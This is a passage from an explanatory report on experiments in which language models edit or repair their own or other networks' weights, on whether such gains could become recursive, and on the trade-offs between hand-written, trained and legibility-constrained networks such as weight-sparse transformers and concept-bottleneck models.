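Fan and colleagues ruled out changes to the output layer and edits that only rescale a whole matrix, since these can act like a change in sampling settings. The repair that Claude found for the small Qwen model would have broken this rule. But they also gave the model a lot of help by telling it to look for the cause of the failures in its diagnosis and supplying a function that calculates W − αuuᵀW, the form of Astra's edit.

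### Submitted and withdrawn edits

In the first protocol, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. One session allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, which made every test slow. The model found that its activations repeated every 32 tokens while it was looping, and wrote an edit to stop this. The edit helped on ten problems where the model looped but not on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it.

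A second session limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which left time for more tests. The model first edited layers 56 and 48, where finished and unfinished answers differed strongly, but these edits mostly made the results worse. It then removed 5% of the direction that separated the two kinds of answers at layer 8. This edit did better in all three of the model's tests, and the model submitted it.

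The second protocol added a check on 256 reserved practice problems that the model couldn't read. The model saw the result before deciding whether to submit or withdraw its edit. It submitted an edit in three of the first eight sessions. In three others it found no edit worth keeping, and in the remaining two it withdrew its edit after the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. Two sessions under an earlier version of this protocol had also produced nothing.

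| Edit | Accuracy on 490 new problems | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | |
| First protocol: weaken one direction in layer 8 | 58.3% | +1.1 |
| Session 1: raise the time-step bias by 3 in 7 layers | 57.8% | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| Session 2: reverse one direction in layer 63 | 61.3% | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| Session 8: raise the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 63.8% | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

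The model answered each problem eight times, and the two larger gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The first-protocol edit gained 1.1 points, and an edit with no effect would show a gain at least that large about 4% of the time.

The improvement came from finishing more answers. The original model finished 66.4% of its answers before running out of tokens and got 57.2% of the total right, which is 86% of those it finished. After session 8's edit, it finished 73.9% and got 63.8% right, which is again 86% of those it finished. The figure is the same for session 2's edit. As with the smaller Qwen, there is no sign that the model learned any mathematics. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished ones were just too long, and a higher token limit might reduce the edit's advantage.

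### What did the best edit require the model to understand?

In 48 of the model's 64 layers, a mechanism called linear attention keeps a running memory of the text that fades slightly at every token. The time-step bias helps set how fast it fades. A layer that keeps 93% of its memory at each token has about 10% left after 32 tokens, while one that keeps 91% has about 5% left. The model's explanation for its best edit was that faster fading would make its long reasoning less likely to get stuck.

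That is plausible, but the edit adds the same number everywhere, so the model didn't need to know what any particular layer does. Other sessions treated the fading differently. Session 1 raised the bias by six times as much in seven layers and gained almost nothing. Session 6 slowed the fading in nine layers, then withdrew the edit. This looks more like trying out a setting than repairing a fault the model had located. A script that tested a few values of the bias might have found the same edit.

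### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second task, the model had to find a specific fault in a copy of itself. Fan and colleagues replaced eight rows of an MLP matrix in the copy's layer 30 with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's usual variation. The copy then solved none of 200 new problems. The researchers gave this copy to the undamaged model and told it only that some values were corrupted.

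After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model limited every weight in the damaged matrix to 15 times the median, and the copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On 600 image problems that the model had not used during the repair, the copy improved from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. The model could have opened the original weights on disk, but Fan and colleagues checked the code it ran and found that it never did.

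The diagnosis was only partly right, because the model also concluded that the damage was widespread and applied its limit to 19 healthy matrices. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to layer 30, the copy scored 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes had lowered its score by 22 points.

The repair also didn't reconstruct what the eight rows had done, and they still contained noise about ten times as large as the original weights. In an earlier trial on easy problems, noise twice that size had done no measurable harm. The repair evidently required finding the matrix and shrinking its extreme values, but not understanding what layer 30 computes.

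### Why did the smaller models fail?

Fan and colleagues gave both tasks to versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. About 90% of the smallest model's self-editing code failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. Its edited version solved nothing in any of 17 tests, yet it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

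None of the three models repaired its damaged copy. The 9-billion-weight model's code printed evidence of the damage, a spread for the damaged matrix about eight times that of any other, but the model didn't mention it.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The comparison on the damaged copies supports this, although each size had only one session. The self-editing results are weaker evidence, because the largest model had many more sessions and withdrew in most of them. It also withdrew in its one completed session with the same token limit as the smaller models. The ability to run an experiment and act on the result clearly improved with size.

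### Would another editor have done as well?

Fan and colleagues did not test this. A proper test would have the 27-billion-weight model edit a different network and have an equally capable model edit the 27-billion-weight one, with the same tools in both cases.

There is little reason to think self-knowledge helped. When Llama learned to explain its own features, it received the activations directly, in a format it already used. Here the model got its weights and activations as numbers in a Python session, just as an outsider would. It also had to test its hypotheses about itself, and most were wrong.

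Outside editors can also improve models that already work fairly well. When Hu and colleagues had Astra edit Qwen3.5-9B, one edit raised its instruction-following score from 89.3% to 91.1%, and another raised its science score from 72.5% to 75.5%. These gains are similar in size to those from self-editing, although the targets and tests are too different for a ranking and Astra is a much stronger model.

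### Why these gains are not recursive

Fan and colleagues begin their paper with Alan Turing's 1947 remark that a machine could learn from experience by altering its own instructions. As The Rio Times points out, Turing added, "but this of course does not get us very far."

Each of the preprint's eight consecutive sessions started from the original weights, with the original model as the editor. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points are not cumulative. The preprint claims that the model's accuracy only rises over the sessions, but this is because the three edits happened to arrive in order from worst to best, which three unrelated edits would do one time in six. A ninth session could lower accuracy, since the check compares each new edit with the original model instead of the best version so far.

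To show recursive improvement, an experiment would need each edited model to make the next edit, and the gains could not shrink. If the first edit adds 6 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 12. The test problems would also need to get harder along the way, because no score can rise above 100%.

Even steady gains wouldn't prove that the model was getting better at editing, since an editor of constant ability could also produce them. To test for this, the original model should also write edits for each later version. If its edits work as well as those the later versions write for themselves, the later versions are not better editors.

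Removing a fault is unlikely to pass this test because each fault can be removed only once. If the model had finished every answer and still got 86% of them right, its accuracy would have stopped at 86%. The next edit has less left to fix, unless the repair also makes the model better at editing.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, came closest to running the test. They used Qwen3.8-27B and repeated the following steps five times:

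1. The current model answers 500 fresh mathematics problems and studies its answers, activations and weights.
2. In eight separate sessions, it writes programs that edit its weights. An edit may change each matrix by at most 10% of its size.
3. The system scores all the edits on 500 hidden problems, the same ones every time.
4. If the best edit beats the current model, the system adds it to the weights, and the edited model becomes the next editor.

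The gains on the hidden problems were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. Choosing the best of eight edits each time probably inflated even these. On a separate set of problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75% over the whole process, or 29 more right answers out of 2,000. The Illinois experiment used twice as many answers per problem, and its 95% intervals still extended about 1.5 points either way, so this 1.45-point gain could be chance.

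Zhang and Li also scored the intermediate versions on the separate problems, but published only the first and last scores. They didn't run a comparison in which the original model kept writing the edits. Later editors could read the best programs from earlier rounds, so they might have done better because of those programs rather than their new weights. The experiment shows that a model can accept several of its own edits and still write working ones, but the gains were neither steady nor growing.

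### Self-referential weight matrices

A network can also change its own weights without examining them. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks of this kind in the early 1990s, and Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version with him. Its weight matrix W turns each input x into an output y and three instructions for changing W:

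(y, k, q, β) = Wx

W′ = W + s(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

The vector k selects the response to change, q selects the response to copy from, and s, which is β converted to a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. (The full version also rescales x, k and q.) If k has length 1 and s is 0.5, the new response to k is halfway between the old responses to k and q. This is a rank-one edit much like ROME's, except that the matrix itself produces the key, the value and the strength. Since W also produces the next k, q and β, each change affects later ones.

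Gradient descent sets only the starting values of W, which lead W to change itself in useful ways. Given one example of each of five handwritten characters, the network classified new examples correctly 97.4% of the time. This was about as good as DeltaNet, a similar network in which a separate, fixed matrix determines the weight changes. When the images switched from characters to photographs partway through, the self-referential network was slightly more accurate on the photographs, at 53.3% compared with DeltaNet's 50.4%.

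This network modifies itself at every step, but it has no description of its weights and produces no explanation for its changes. It applies a rule learned through gradient descent on similar tasks. Qwen3.5-27B wrote its edits as short programs with explanations. People can read, test and undo these edits even when the explanations are wrong.

The best Illinois edit involved both kinds of self-modification. The 48 layers it changed use a later version of DeltaNet, so each already updates a small matrix at every token by a learned rule. The model raised the time-step bias, which made the results of those updates fade faster.

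## Would a superhuman designer write weights by hand or train them?

All the language models that edited themselves started from weights that gradient descent had set. A far more intelligent system might skip gradient descent and write a whole network from scratch, as Astra did for Breakout. Whether this would be a good idea depends on which side is right in an old dispute in AI research over whether to build knowledge into a system by hand or let the system learn it.

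### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better. The writer Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, identifies search and learning as the main methods of this kind.

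Sutton's observation is a generalisation about human researchers. It doesn't necessarily apply to a superhuman designer, which might know much better things to build in than people do. Such a designer would also be using computation when it reasoned about which weights to write, and Sutton's observation doesn't establish whether training would be a better use of that computation. The stronger claim, that training beats hand design for any designer, however intelligent, needs a separate argument.

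### Where the detail comes from

According to that argument, most of the information in a large model is detail, such as names, dates, spellings, idioms and what things look like. A designer can't work these details out by reasoning, because they could easily have been different. It has to get them from data, and gradient descent does this efficiently.

Suppose a network has to know the birthdays of a million people. If birthdays fall evenly through the year, each takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits to record, so the whole list takes about a megabyte. A more intelligent designer can't make the list shorter, and a designer who has never seen it can only guess, and will be right for about one person in 365. Astra had a similar problem with handwritten digits, where its networks did worse than a simple comparison with average images.

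Gradient descent is efficient because in practice it uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change it. Doing this for all the weights takes about as much computation as two extra runs of the network. Nudging one weight at a time and running the network again would take a trillion runs for a trillion weights.

A trillion-weight model has about 49 million times as many weights as the 20,486-weight network that Astra wrote for Breakout. At Kundu's rate of 4.63 tokens per weight, printing the larger model's weights would take 4.63 trillion tokens. A designer that produced 100 tokens per second would need almost 1,500 years, but a million copies could finish in about half a day. Length alone therefore wouldn't stop a designer with enough hardware. Choosing the values is harder, especially since the right value for one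 weight depends on many others.

A designer could also write a program that generates the weights. In the simplified Breakout neuron, for example, a short loop could fill in the weight for every position of the ball. This helps only if the content is compressible. There are at most 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so they can produce at most 2ⁿ different networks. Since there are 365^1,000,000 possible lists of a million birthdays, nearly all of them need a program about a megabyte long. Such a program is shorter than a trillion weights, but it has to contain the list in some form, and the designer still has to get the list from somewhere.

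Data can enter a network without gradient descent. Ok and Lee cite Dugan and colleagues, who built MLPs by hand to store facts. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), a language model reads an entire table and writes every weight of a small network meant to predict one of the table's columns. The model can't run code or test the network, so it has to do the statistics by reasoning. This method still needs the table, but it doesn't need a training algorithm.

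However, this detail only has to come from data once. A model that redesigns itself already has facts such as people's birthdays in its weights and can leave them there. The need for data is therefore a strong objection to writing a large model from scratch, but a much weaker one to editing an existing model.

### Designs that training misses

People who expect hand design to matter often compare training to evolution. Steel bones would be stronger, but evolution works by small changes, and no small genetic change makes bone slightly more like steel. An engineer can go straight to the finished design. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it may miss algorithms that work only when complete.

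One such task is deciding whether a list of 30 random bits has an odd number of ones. A programmer can add the bits and check whether the total is odd. But a rule that uses only 29 of the bits is right only half the time, because the last bit can reverse the answer. A network that has learned most of the rule does no better than one that has learned nothing, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

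Better training can sometimes supply the missing steps. If the network is given the right answer after every bit, it only has to learn to reverse its answer whenever it reads a one. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small networks that learned this version of the task perfectly. When steps are missing, a superhuman designer might therefore improve the training instead of writing the weights by hand.

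Hand-written networks can be much smaller than trained ones, but the difference can exaggerate the limits of training. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. In April 2026 the smallest hand-written entry had 10 distinct weights and the smallest trained one had 62. Hand-written networks can be smaller because gradient descent doesn't need to find their weights. But the first trained entries, by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, had 6,080 and 1,644 weights, and better training techniques account for much of the reduction since then.

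*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far. Lehmann used 20 unpublished puzzle games so no model could remember a solution. Language models read each game's code, but not the test levels, and wrote the weights of a network with a fixed design. He also trained networks of the same design on the levels the language models had been shown.

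| Method | Success on new levels |
|---|---|
| Training the fixed network | at most 11% |
| Writing its weights, best language model | 56% |
| Designing and writing a network, four strongest models | 68–90% |
| Writing a Python program, the same four models | 97–100% |

The first two rows mostly reflect the information each method had. The language models could read the rules, while the trained networks had to infer them from a few levels. The fixed network wasn't too small, because it could learn to play the test levels when Lehmann also trained it on them. He then took the networks that the best language model had designed, reset their weights and trained them. They solved 1% of the levels, which is a better sign that training misses some designs. Lehmann cites a similar result by Springer and Kenyon for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. A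 very small network can compute its rules exactly, but networks of that size rarely learn them.

But the last row of the table gives a reason to write ordinary programs instead of weights. They did better than the networks that the models designed, and they took less time per move. The networks were effectively programs too, since 93% of their weights were exactly zero and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. Arithmetic and tree search, which explores possible moves and the replies to them, are also usually better as code. If a task has a short program, a designer can write the program and let the network call it, as language models already do with calculators. Lehmann notes that tasks without a short program may turn out differently.

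### How much of a trained network is an algorithm?

Hand design has more to offer if large networks consist mostly of algorithms that someone could extract and improve. Michaud and colleagues tried to automate the extraction. They studied recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a set of activations, the hidden state, between items. Their method has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
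2. Replace its weights with simpler ones that give the same behaviour.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and treat each cluster as a combination of bits or whole numbers.
4. Find the shortest formulas that give the next state and the output.

When a network had learned to add binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters. The method interpreted these as two bits, the current digit of the sum and the carry. If the carry is b and the next two digits are c and d, the formulas it found were

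new digit = 1 if b + c + d is odd, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if b + c + d is at least 2, otherwise 0

The program extracted from the network adds numbers the way people usually do by hand. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing could have shown. The proof covers the program, not the network, but an editor could replace the network with the program.

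The method recovered correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed, for instance, on whether zeros or ones were more common in a list, because the network represented the answer as a continuous quantity instead of a few distinct states. The conditions were favourable, since all 62 tasks were small and had exact rules, and the networks had learned them perfectly.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extended the idea to small transformers. They first translate a transformer into a program in a version of RASP, then delete every part that makes little difference to the output. The translation is exact if a rescaling step in each layer can be simplified, but it can be very long. For a four-layer network that finds the most common character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines before the deletions and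 three after. Those three lines count the characters and choose the most common.

Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which a network could handle strings longer than those it was trained on. They also succeeded on 9 of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as balanced brackets. They failed on all six tasks for which no network could handle longer strings. Those networks may have learned a collection of shortcuts rather than a rule, which would leave no short program to find. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training text is so varied, but they think it may contain short programs for particular jobs.

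Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for such programs in real language models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Python programs to predict, from the text alone, which tokens each attention head would attend to. They then put the programs in place of the heads' own attention patterns. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. (A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens, so this would raise it to 11.6.)

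This is a smaller part of the network than it sounds, because many of the replaced heads did very little. They attended mostly to the first token, and in one of the models, deleting them did no more harm than replacing them. A program for an attention pattern also replaces only some of a head's weights. If each token has d activations, a GPT-2 layer has about 2d² weights that determine attention patterns, 2d² that determine what the heads copy and 8d² in the MLP. A quarter of the first group is 0.5d², or about 4% of the layer's 12d² weights. The programs leave the MLPs unchanged, and these seem to do much of the factual recall.

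A larger part of a language model may have a regular form. McCoy (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the process that produces a model's internal representations with an equation that builds them from symbols. The model's behaviour stayed largely the same on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language tasks. But a regular form doesn't reduce the amount of content. "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" have the same structure, but neither fact can be worked out from the other.

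### Training most of a network and rewriting the rest

A designer could combine the two methods by training a network on data, finding the parts that carry out algorithms and rewriting only those. The edits by Li and colleagues are small examples of this approach. For the transformer that couldn't combine "jump" with other words, Claude could use the grammar's rule directly, and its edit changed 257 weights. Gradient descent could learn the rule from enough commands generated from the grammar and worked almost as well, but it changed 152,718 weights.

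An editor's knowledge can also reduce the need for new data. Claude used 64 labelled noisy photographs and 64 clean ones to make an image classifier cope with noise. Its program found neurons that were almost idle and changed them to detect noise and subtract its effect. Ordinary fine-tuning needed 4,096 photographs of each kind to do as well without damaging the classifier's other abilities. Claude's knowledge of noise still came from data, but that data had already been collected for its own training.

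Reading the network also helped. Claude's program improved the classifier's score by 31.75 points when it could see the weights and outputs, but by only 10.78 when it had only the network's structure. Each figure comes from one session. In all these cases, the new ability used things the network already represented. Li and colleagues leave the construction of new representations to future work.

Training hand-written networks has worked badly. When Lehmann trained his with PPO, they lost most of their ability. Random noise as large as PPO's first change to the weights had the same effect, so the networks seem to depend on very exact values. He then asked three language models to write sturdier weights. Two wrote networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise, but PPO's first change to these networks was 10 to 100 times larger and still did most of the damage. A designer would probably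 have to rewrite parts after training or keep later training from changing them.

The benefit also depends on how much there is to rewrite. If algorithms account for a fraction p of a network's computation, then making them cost nothing speeds up the whole network by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

This is 1.04 if p is 4% and 2 if p is 50%. But this limit applies only to speed. A better planning method could improve a model's answers by far more than its share of the weights would suggest, because the model might use it on every difficult problem. This is probably the best argument for the hybrid, although nobody has yet found such a method in a large model's weights and improved it.

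### Is weight editing the bitter lesson applied to AI research?

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge draws the opposite conclusion from the November 2026 experiments. It argues that handmade methods eventually lose to methods that scale, and that the same should happen in AI research, where human researchers still write training code and tune settings by hand. On this view, AI systems that work directly on weights would replace these researchers, just as learning replaced hand-written rules for playing chess.

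This is a reasonable prediction about who will do AI research, since more computation can supply more AI researchers. But those researchers wouldn't necessarily write weights. They could spend the same computation on better training, and for tasks without a short program the evidence so far favours training. Weight editing would follow Sutton's pattern only if its results kept improving as editors got more computation. Claude's repair of the small Qwen model did improve with more practice problems, but the fault limits how much a repair can improve the model. Zhang and Li's five rounds of self-editing produced hardly any gain.

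The two approaches might also merge. A designer that adjusts millions of weights to fit millions of examples is carrying out a learning algorithm, even if it chooses each change by reasoning. It might discover a learning algorithm much better than gradient descent, which could make today's training obsolete without anyone designing weights by hand. This would fit Sutton's bitter lesson, which is about general methods that use computation, and gradient descent is only one of them.

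### What should each side expect?

If training keeps its advantage, more capable language models will write better networks for games and controllers, but will still do badly at tasks like recognising handwriting unless they fit the weights to data. Better extraction tools will find more short programs in large models, but those programs will still cover a small part of the weights. AI systems free to choose between the two methods will spend most of their computation on training and use weight editing for repairs.

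If writing weights by hand is going to replace training, programs should be able to replace more of a network as interpretability tools improve, eventually including the MLPs. This might happen sooner in networks built to be easy to interpret. Stronger evidence would be that rewriting an algorithm inside a large model makes it better at reasoning, when using the same amount of compute for further training does not.

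The Algorithmic Bridge's view implies that direct work on weights will eventually beat gradient descent even at learning detail. A fair test would give a language model and a training algorithm the same images of digits and the same total computation, including what the language model uses to think, and then increase the computation for both. Neither Astra's digit networks nor Lehmann's games provide this test, because the two sides had different information.

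## Can networks be built to be legible, and at what cost?

Most of the weights in Astra's Breakout network were zero, which probably helped Claude and Astra decompile it, because a neuron with few connections can do only a few things. Researchers can also add conditions to ordinary training so that gradient descent produces a network easier to read or edit.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After each step of gradient descent, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

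The network with three features and two neurons has six weights leading from features to neurons, and five of them are non-zero. Giving each feature its own neuron takes three neurons and nine weights, but only three of the nine are non-zero. The sparse version is wider, and its features no longer interfere.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a piece of quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it:

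1. Give every neuron and every channel an on-off switch. (A channel is one entry in the lists of activations that parts of the network pass to each other.)
2. Freeze anything that is switched off at its average activation.
3. Use gradient descent to find switch settings that keep the loss on the task low with as few parts as possible.
4. Stop at a loss of 0.15, which means that the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%, and count the connections that remain.

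The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, the model did badly on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early MLP layer produces two signals. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second from it, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. These parts have 41 connections in total, so an editor who changed them would have to check the other 32 for side effects. A single neuron in a dense model can have thousands of connections.

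Another circuit decides whether a list contains other lists. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Reading the circuit therefore revealed a design flaw, which is a good starting point for redesign, the fourth level of legibility.

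Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people may need automated interpretability to understand them. One researcher estimates that the models are about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

### Does pruning find the real circuit?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits here too. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "when" after a clause about a woman and "is" after one about a man. About 30 parts were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "she" or "he". With enough parts to switch off, pruning may find a combination that gives the right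 answer by chance.

In another test, the model completed sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her" to match the first name's gender. Drori pruned on sentences that paired a man with a woman, where a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it was evidently using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of these same-gender sentences wrong. An editor who trusted one of those circuits would misunderstand how the model works.

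Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He also set switched-off parts to zero instead of their average values, which gives smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial share of the non-zero ones had an interpretation of their own, far more than in dense models.

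### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model might also help explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges at every layer that convert each model's activations into the other's. Training penalised the pair if using a bridge to switch models partway through a computation changed the dense model's answer.

The researchers then changed the sparse channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change back into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests changed activations, so an editor would still have to work out which of the dense model's weights to change.

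### Concept-bottleneck models

A concept-bottleneck model has to describe its input using concepts that people have named, then calculate its answer from that description. A bird classifier might predict "yellow breast" and "curved beak" before naming the species. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), strict versions often lose accuracy because the named concepts leave out information that the task needs. Newer versions add a channel for information the concepts don't cover.

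Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the largest such model covered here, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. They work at Guide Labs, the company that built it. Just before the output layer, a module splits the activations h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k combines directions for about 33,000 named concepts, u combines directions for about three times as many concepts that the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. The output layer only multiplies by a matrix, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. If k, u and ε contribute 3, 2 and 1 points to a token, its score is 6, and an engineer can see which named concepts produced the 3 points from k.

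Concepts account for 88% of the scores on average by Madsen and colleagues' measure, which counts both named and unnamed concepts. In the example, the measure would be 5/6, or 83%, although named concepts supply only half of the score.

The module contains 4% of the model's weights, so it adds little computation. Its effect on ability is harder to judge:

| | Steerling-8B | Average of similar-sized open models |
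|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training, seven tests | 51.6 | 57.8 |
| After instruction training, six tests | 33.6 | 45.4 |

Madsen and colleagues say the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also had different data and designs, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of legibility. A better comparison is between models trained with and without the module at several sizes. From this, they conclude that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. But the list of concepts made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, which distorts the trend. The fitted curves even imply that models with the module would eventually overtake those without it. All these figures come from Guide Labs.

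A small penalty for legibility would be less surprising than it sounds, because the module makes only the last step readable. It can show that the concept of publishing raised the score of "journal", but not how the transformer computed that publishing was relevant. That computation uses weights much like any other model's.

The concepts may also be less separate than their names suggest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a component that predicts a concept can also carry other information, so changing it may have unexpected effects. Madsen and colleagues penalised overlap between named and unnamed concepts during training, but their measure of this overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 after instruction training.

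### Training a network to be edited

A network could also be easy to edit without being easy to understand. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, trained image classifiers by rehearsing the edits that language models tend to make. Each rehearsal has four steps:

1. Choose a concept, such as a species of bird, and a class to move it to.
2. Find a direction d that separates images of this concept from other images in the activations that the final layer receives.
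3. Temporarily add βd to the final layer's weights for the new class and subtract βd from those for the old class, where β sets the size of the edit.
4. Penalise the network if new images of the concept don't move to the new class, or if predictions for other images change. Then undo the edit and let gradient descent adjust the original weights.

If β is 2 and an image measures 0.5 along d, the new class gains one point and the old class loses one. An image at a right angle to d is unaffected. The network therefore learns to keep each concept in its own direction.

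GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the finished classifiers without using gradients, making at most eight edits per request. Each request was either to move a concept or to correct a mistake. An edit's score is the share of targeted images it fixed minus the share of other images it harmed.

| Training method | Astra | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence | 0.63 | 0.65 |
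| Rehearsing edits made by gradient descent | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Rehearsing language models' edits | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The lead over the older method in the third row could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from networks that were otherwise hard to edit. The largest improvement was in Opus's score for moving bird species, which rose from 0.33 to 0.76. In four of the nine settings, the ordinary networks were already easy to edit and preparation added little. Two weaker language models did not reliably benefit from preparation.

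Of 600 edits by Astra and Opus, 587 changed the final layer, and only 18 changed an earlier one. Even on prepared networks, the edits lowered overall accuracy by three or four percentage points. The rehearsals make clean changes easier, which is the third level of legibility, but they don't explain how the network recognises a bird. They also require the designer to know roughly what kind of edit someone will want. If the goal is to invent a better way of reasoning, the editor can't supply examples of that edit in advance.

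### The cost in compute

The performance cost of legibility can be defined as

K = (compute for a legible network) / (compute for an ordinary network of equal ability)

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse transformers, which are built to be legible, take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary transformers of similar capability.

Guide Labs spent about 21 days pretraining Steerling-8B on 320 graphics processors. If an ordinary model took that long, a weight-sparse model of equal ability would take 2,100 to 21,000 days on the same processors, or roughly 6 to 58 years. This assumes that the factor of 100 to 1,000 is the same for large models as for the small ones Gao and colleagues trained, which nobody has tested. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it was still difficult in November 2026 to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of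 non-zero weights.

### Will the cost come down?

Legible networks may always be less efficient, partly because they share fewer neurons between features. GPT-2 XL's neurons write to a shared list of activations, which would have to be 192 times as long to give each neuron its own entry. A network that can't share has to be much wider or do without some of its features. Gao and colleagues found that even their sparse models spread some concepts over several parts that also had other functions, and they suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful.

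Hardware is another obstacle. Graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, and the scattered weights of a sparse network don't form full blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on full blocks, but only about 60 trillion by other means. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would fall short, because connecting any weight to any calculation takes up space on the chip.

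However, present methods for training sparse networks are wasteful. Many neurons die during training, meaning they stop contributing, and the programs mostly multiply by all the zeros in a sparse matrix instead of skipping them. If one weight in a thousand is non-zero, skipping the zeros would cut this arithmetic a thousandfold. Even if the remaining arithmetic ran at a sixteenth of the speed, the calculation could be about 60 times faster, ignoring the time needed to fetch scattered weights from memory.

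Skipping zeros could speed up training much less than it could speed up running a finished model. Each training step has three large multiplications of similar size, and the one that calculates how to change the weights still uses full matrices. Until someone finds a way around this, skipping zeros can make training at most three times faster. Running a finished model doesn't involve that multiplication, so this limit doesn't apply.

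Sparse models will therefore probably become more efficient, but there is little reason to expect them to become as efficient as dense ones. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement, but doubt that sparse models will ever match the abilities of the best dense models. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency "a terrible cost" and accepts the drawback of having to train a new model for the sake of clean circuits.

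### Who would pay?

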